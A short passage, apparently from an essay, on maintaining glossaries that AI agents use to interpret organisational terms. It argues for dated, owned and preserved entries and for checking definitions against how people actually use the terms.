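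A wrong entry can do more harm than a missing one, because an agent may ask what a term means if it finds no definition, but has no reason to ask if it finds an outdated one. Each entry therefore needs an owner and a start date. The firm should also keep old entries. If a hospital changed its "do not resuscitate" wristband from blue to purple on 1 June, an agent would need the old entry to interpret an April note about a blue band.

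Even an up-to-date glossary records only what people are supposed to mean, and the orbiter's programmers had a document that did the same. An operator can check the glossary against actual use by asking people what they meant in a few dozen recent uses of a term, as Jayatilake and Oyibo did with the abbreviations in patients' notes.
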